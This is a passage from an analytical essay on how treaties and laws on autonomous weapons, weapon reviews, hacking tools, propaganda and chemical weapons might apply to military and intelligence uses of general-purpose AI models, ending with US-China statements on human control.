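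Other records show intentions that satellites would miss, such as the choice of Taiwanese targets for simulated strikes. But these records are closer to intelligence than to proof, because users can lie, boast or simulate weapons they will never make. The records would be most useful alongside physical evidence, for example to help an agency decide which factory or test site to watch.

Governments could make the arrangement formal. Scher lists 28 possible checks on forbidden AI research, including requiring developers to keep records and disclose them on request, monitoring what people ask running models to do, and stationing auditors inside companies. For the auditors, he cites the inspectors that the US nuclear regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. These proposals concern research on AI itself, but the same records could hold evidence of missile design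 or hacking.

A careful user can avoid this monitoring by moving to open-weight models or local software, as some of the users Anthropic banned had already prepared to do. If governments began to treat chat records as treaty evidence, serious weapons programs would have another reason to switch, and the companies would be left monitoring amateurs.

Another gap is that American officers use models in Maven on classified networks, which keeps that use hidden. American companies' records might therefore let Washington learn a good deal about Russian or Yemeni programs but let Moscow learn nothing about American ones. A rival government would have little reason to accept an inspection scheme that worked in only one direction.

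Rival governments would also doubt what AI companies report. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which cases to publish, sell their models to governments and compete with some of the Chinese companies they accuse. Outsiders cannot check the underlying conversations. A false accusation from a company could do real damage in a crisis, and a developer known to report its customers would find it harder to sell to foreign ministries. An international body could examine the records under confidentiality rules, but companies and their governments would have to give it access.

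Privacy sets another limit, because a search for rare weapons programs would have to cover many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to such programs, and a filter flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 weapons accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Staff would have to read private conversations to tell them apart. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches for hidden AI projects, and a court could approve searches of chat records in the same way. That would protect most users, but inspectors would need to suspect someone before they could search, so they would be much less likely to discover a program nobody knew about.

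## Treaties and talks organised by weapon or type of operation

Chip registers, inspectors and company records help only if a rule covers what they find. Each treaty on weapons or crime has a short phrase that sets its scope. Some phrases refer to what an item can do, others to what its makers designed it for or what people do with it. This difference alone can put a general-purpose model under one treaty and outside another.

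### Autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Since 2017, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed whether these weapons need their own rules. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the group's working definition, "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

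A general-purpose model alone doesn't meet this definition, because it contains no weapon. But it can be a component of a system that does, whatever its developer intended. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that the definition depends on capability, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or main function. An exporter can keep a model off the control lists by showing that nobody designed it for a weapon, but that argument wouldn't work under this definition. If an army connected an office assistant to a drone and let it choose whom to attack, the combination would be an autonomous weapon.

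The definition doesn't cover tools that engineers use to make a weapon. The Russian freelancers' drone swarm would have met the definition if it had worked, but Claude would not have been part of the weapon, because it only wrote code for the swarm.

It is less clear where the "combination" ends. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which EJIL: Talk! takes to mean necessary for the weapon to work. That would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording only requires the parts to operate together. In a network of sensors and launchers, the part that finds a target and the part that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the components in advance. Read literally, the definition could include a language model that summarises intelligence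 reports, if the summaries might reach an autonomous weapon. The chair said the new wording means the same as the old. If he is wrong, the change matters more for general-purpose models than for weather stations, because an army may connect the same model to almost everything it runs.

The requirement that no human intervenes is a much firmer limit. An officer orders each strike in Maven, so Maven falls outside the definition. SIPRI likewise concluded that an earlier draft would not have covered decision-support systems. But the definition doesn't specify how much the human has to do. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approving targets could become a formality. An army could probably stay outside the definition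 by having people approve targets they have no time to check.

Some rules the group discussed would be hard to satisfy with a general-purpose model. According to ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but nobody can trace what a model learned from much of the internet. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, also recommended a legal review whenever a change significantly affects how a system selects and engages targets. If the Pentagon let general-purpose models choose targets and kept to its 30-day schedule for adopting new ones, each replacement would probably require another review.

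The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would have limited autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Without that limit, a weapon could strike a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a day but had since returned to ordinary service. Vals AI's tests support both additions, because general-purpose models often marked ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets.

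In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, governments disagreed about what the report was for. Austria wanted to negotiate a binding protocol and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new limits and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no obligations and didn't require anyone to share source code or training data.

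The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, but its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The parties did agree to keep talking, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) calls the agreement watered down and notes that it leaves open whether future measures will be binding. The definition suits general-purpose models better than a design test would, but it has no legal force.

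### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

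Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system falls under Article 36. On the narrow reading, a weapon or means of warfare is something that does harm or directly delivers it. Armies have never sent maps, radios or spreadsheets for legal review, though all of them help to choose targets. The broad reading relies on the word "method", which concerns how a force fights, and software that proposes and ranks hundreds of targets a day changes that more than many new munitions do. EJIL: Talk! also points out that the duty to review could apply if the software counts as a component of an autonomous weapon under the new definition, even though it isn't a weapon itself. It is unclear whether the expert group intended this.

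The broad reading seems right for software that ranks targets but excessive for software that tidies reports. A general-purpose model does both, so a reviewer cannot sensibly examine the weights alone. Under the official commentary on the protocol, a reviewer should consider a weapon's normal use, not every possible misuse. Cukor's detector had a normal use from the start, but a general-purpose model gets one only when somebody builds a harness for it.

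Shoker, a former OpenAI staff member, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, propose examining the model together with its data, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that does well in a static test may do badly when officers receive thousands of its suggestions and have seconds to consider each one. Developers can't supply the missing evidence, because the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover the law of war. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews, so a rival can't know whether they were thorough.

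### Tools for hacking

The law on hacking tools is older and depends on what the tool was designed for. The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires its parties to punish people who make or supply a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or interfering with data or systems. They must also intend somebody to use it for such an offence, and the article exempts authorised testing and protection.

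The drafters knew that attackers and defenders use many of the same tools. According to their explanatory report, they considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool met that test. They also rejected covering every tool that a criminal might use, because then only the supplier's intent would have separated a crime from ordinary business. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools.

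The offence almost certainly excludes general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured test network, but nobody designed it primarily for illegal break-ins, and OpenAI doesn't intend customers to use it that way. The word "adapted" extends the offence to changes that somebody makes after the developer has finished. A criminal who fine-tuned an open-weight model to write malware and sold it on a forum could be guilty, as could somebody who sold a harness built to attack other people's networks. The law works reasonably well here, since Guru and colleagues found that the harness distinguished the most dangerous hacking operation in their study from the others.

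The United Nations cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses the same phrase in its Article 11 and adds obtaining such tools to the list. Russia and China both signed it, though neither joined the Budapest Convention. Governments that disagree on much else about the internet have therefore accepted the same test, and a general-purpose model falls outside it in both treaties.

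Both conventions commit their parties to punishing criminals, and neither was written to cover hacking by states. The drafters of the Budapest Convention stated that they did not mean to affect what governments do under lawful authority. The start-up Twenty is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted under Article 6 for its work for Cyber Command. Hacking between states is covered mainly by voluntary norms, which a United Nations expert group agreed in 2015. Under one norm, states should not damage critical infrastructure, whatever software they use. Under another, they should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, which raises the old difficulty of deciding whether a model that finds software flaws is malicious.

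### Influence operations

No treaty in wide use covers influence operations as such. The nearest general rule is the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states from interfering in matters that another state may decide for itself, such as its political system. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that coercion defines a forbidden intervention.

Propaganda rarely coerces anyone. The Internet Research Agency's staff lied about who they were, but their readers remained free to vote as they liked. Some lawyers argue that large-scale deception can take away a real choice and so count as coercion. The argument is stronger for attacks on the voting itself. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that manipulating an electoral system to change the result would surely break the rule against intervention. A hacker who alters vote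 counts would therefore have a much weaker legal defence than a propagandist who uses the same model to write ten thousand posts. Coercion is even harder to show when propaganda reaches few people, and company records describe modest results, including videos aimed at Japan that got four views.

The International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace, which the League of Nations sponsored in 1936, deals with propaganda directly. It obliges its parties to stop broadcasts from their territory that incite people elsewhere to acts against internal order or security, or that are likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knows or should know are false. These duties concern the broadcast and not its author, so they apply even if an AI model was involved.

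The convention covers radio, however, and its wording is hard to apply to posts from false accounts on an American company's website. The United States never joined, and Australia, Britain, France and the Netherlands left in the 1980s. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's membership, which has had no visible effect on its propaganda. The convention's history also helps explain why nobody has replaced it. States that value a free press are wary of a broader version, because a government that can decide which foreign statements are false can use that power against honest reporting.

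### Civilian AI laws that leave out military use

Newer laws cover AI in general but exclude most of the state's security work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence and lets each party decide whether to apply it to activities that protect national security. Each law can therefore apply to the same model weights in one use and not in another.

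| Use of the same weights | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients in a public hospital | Applies | Applies |
| Matching accounts for the police | Applies | Applies |
| Hacking for an intelligence service | Does not apply if the system serves only national security | Each party may choose not to apply it |
| Ranking targets for an army | Does not apply if the system serves only military purposes | Does not apply |
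| Office work for an army and a town council | Applies to the product, but not to the army's own use | Applies to the council's use |

Regulators can work with this division because they only have to ask what a particular system is for, not whether the model is civilian or military. The system's harness usually makes its purpose clear. The word "exclusively" also prevents a developer from avoiding the AI Act by finding one military customer.

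The exclusion barely affects the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are separate from its rules on AI systems. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule. Developers of these models must test them and reduce serious risks. The act's preamble mentions offensive hacking and disinformation among the risks to watch, but not help with choosing targets. A European army that licenses one of these commercial models therefore gets one whose developer had to consider cyber and influence risks. A model trained only for an army and never sold to anybody else would probably fall outside these duties, so the separate military model that some critics want would also get the least outside scrutiny.

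### Rules on conduct

There is a good case that the definitions hardly matter, because the most important rules apply to what people do. The GGE's December 2025 draft affirms that the law of war is "applicable regardless of the technology used" and that it places duties on states and individuals, not machines. A commander must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and do everything feasible to check the target. These duties were the same when staff used card indexes. The UN mission could reach a finding about the school in Minab without deciding what Claude had contributed. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether the intruder used Mayhem, Mythos Preview or a guessed password.

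Wang and colleagues similarly advise lawmakers to regulate the uses of civilian AI and their effects instead of the model. Conduct rules also don't need rewriting every time a company releases a better model.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes an additional precaution feasible, the law may require an army to take it. On this view, a model that speeds up targeting also raises the standard of care under conduct rules. For example, if software can compare a target list with public maps in seconds, it becomes harder to excuse a strike on a school that those maps show.

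This reply is convincing for targeting, where the law is detailed, but in practice conduct rules mostly take effect after the harm, and the state that caused it holds the evidence. Shoker and Dorsey would therefore require states to prove before deployment that a targeting system can operate within the law. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, the American office best placed to help, fell from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an army exercise. Nobody outside the Pentagon has verified this, and faster validation isn't necessarily more accurate.

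Conduct rules are weaker for cyber and influence operations than for military ones. States accept few binding limits on hacking one another in peacetime and almost none on covert propaganda, the work a general-purpose model can take over most completely. An army officer, an intelligence officer and a propagandist may therefore use the same model weights under very different legal duties. Conduct rules also do not reassure rivals, because they restrict how states use a capability but not how much of it they build, which is the problem arms control exists to solve.

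### The purpose-based definition of a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the best precedent for covering a technology with many uses. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

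Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. A few tonnes are lawful at an ink factory but would be a chemical weapon at an army depot that makes no ink. The Budapest Convention presumes the opposite, that a program is lawful until a prosecutor shows that its makers designed or adapted it mainly for crime.

The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. A chemical that isn't listed can still be a weapon. Chlorine has never been listed because the world makes enormous amounts of it, yet international investigators could conclude that Syria's air force had used it as a chemical weapon. The schedules didn't include Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the convention already prohibited that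 use. Members added Novichoks to the schedules the following year. An export list that defines items by their technical features would have had a gap until somebody amended it.

Applied to AI, the criterion might cover any capable model together with its harness, unless its owner intended it for a permitted purpose and the harness, fine-tuning data and scale of use were consistent with that purpose. Regulators would then avoid the hopeless task of sorting weights into civilian and military ones. The criterion would also cover open-weight models, because the duty would fall on whoever adapted them. The Russian freelancers' labelled combat images would be good evidence of purpose, as tonnes of thiodiglycol at a depot are.

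The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked because of its permanent inspectorate and the chemical industry's support, as well as its wording. Inspectors regularly visit the industry's plants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test of types, quantities and peaceful purposes but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after joining it.

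The quantity of chemical weapons was also easy to measure, because an army needs tonnes of them and factories need feedstock to make them. A model has no comparable quantity, because anyone who holds it can copy it, and the number of chips running it is little help in working out what they are being used for.

The greatest difference from AI is that members of the chemical weapons treaty had agreed to give up the forbidden purpose completely, and none claims a right to use nerve gas. By contrast, many governments want software that helps them choose targets, and those with capable intelligence services want to hack. A purpose-based AI treaty could therefore forbid only what its parties were willing to renounce, perhaps attacks in which no person chose the target, or sabotage of another country's nuclear command systems. Propaganda would be harder to cover because states would first have to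 agree on how to distinguish deception from persuasion.

Toxicity also limits what the chemical definition covers, whereas nearly every good general-purpose model can search for software flaws and write persuasive text. If all such models were suspect until their owners showed a peaceful purpose, every software company and advertising agency would bear that burden. The separation between the definition and the schedules would transfer better to AI. Negotiators could broadly prohibit a few purposes and keep a shorter, updatable list of things to declare, such as very large data centres or military harnesses above a certain scale.

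### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China, whose companies make most of the strongest AI models, have begun to name one use of AI that they might both reject. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement from Shenzhen two years later was broader and less precise. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

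Bessent also gave a narrower version. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. The agreement covers every military decision if the word "always" applies, but if it is limited to "major" actions, it may not cover a small drone strike or a single launch by a system with standing permission to fire.

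There may be no text to settle the question. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". "Control" usually means more than the "involvement" Bessent described, since an officer who approves a list in seconds is involved but may control very little. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

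On any of these readings, the Maven system used to strike Iran would comply, because officers ordered the strikes. The agreement as reported restricts how far a model may act alone in war, but not how many targets it may propose or how quickly. It doesn't mention hacking, which both countries treat largely as intelligence work, and whether an intrusion counts as a "military decision" may depend on which agency carries it out. Propaganda isn't a military action in the ordinary sense of the words. In September, the two governments had also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which they could use to clarify what "major" means.
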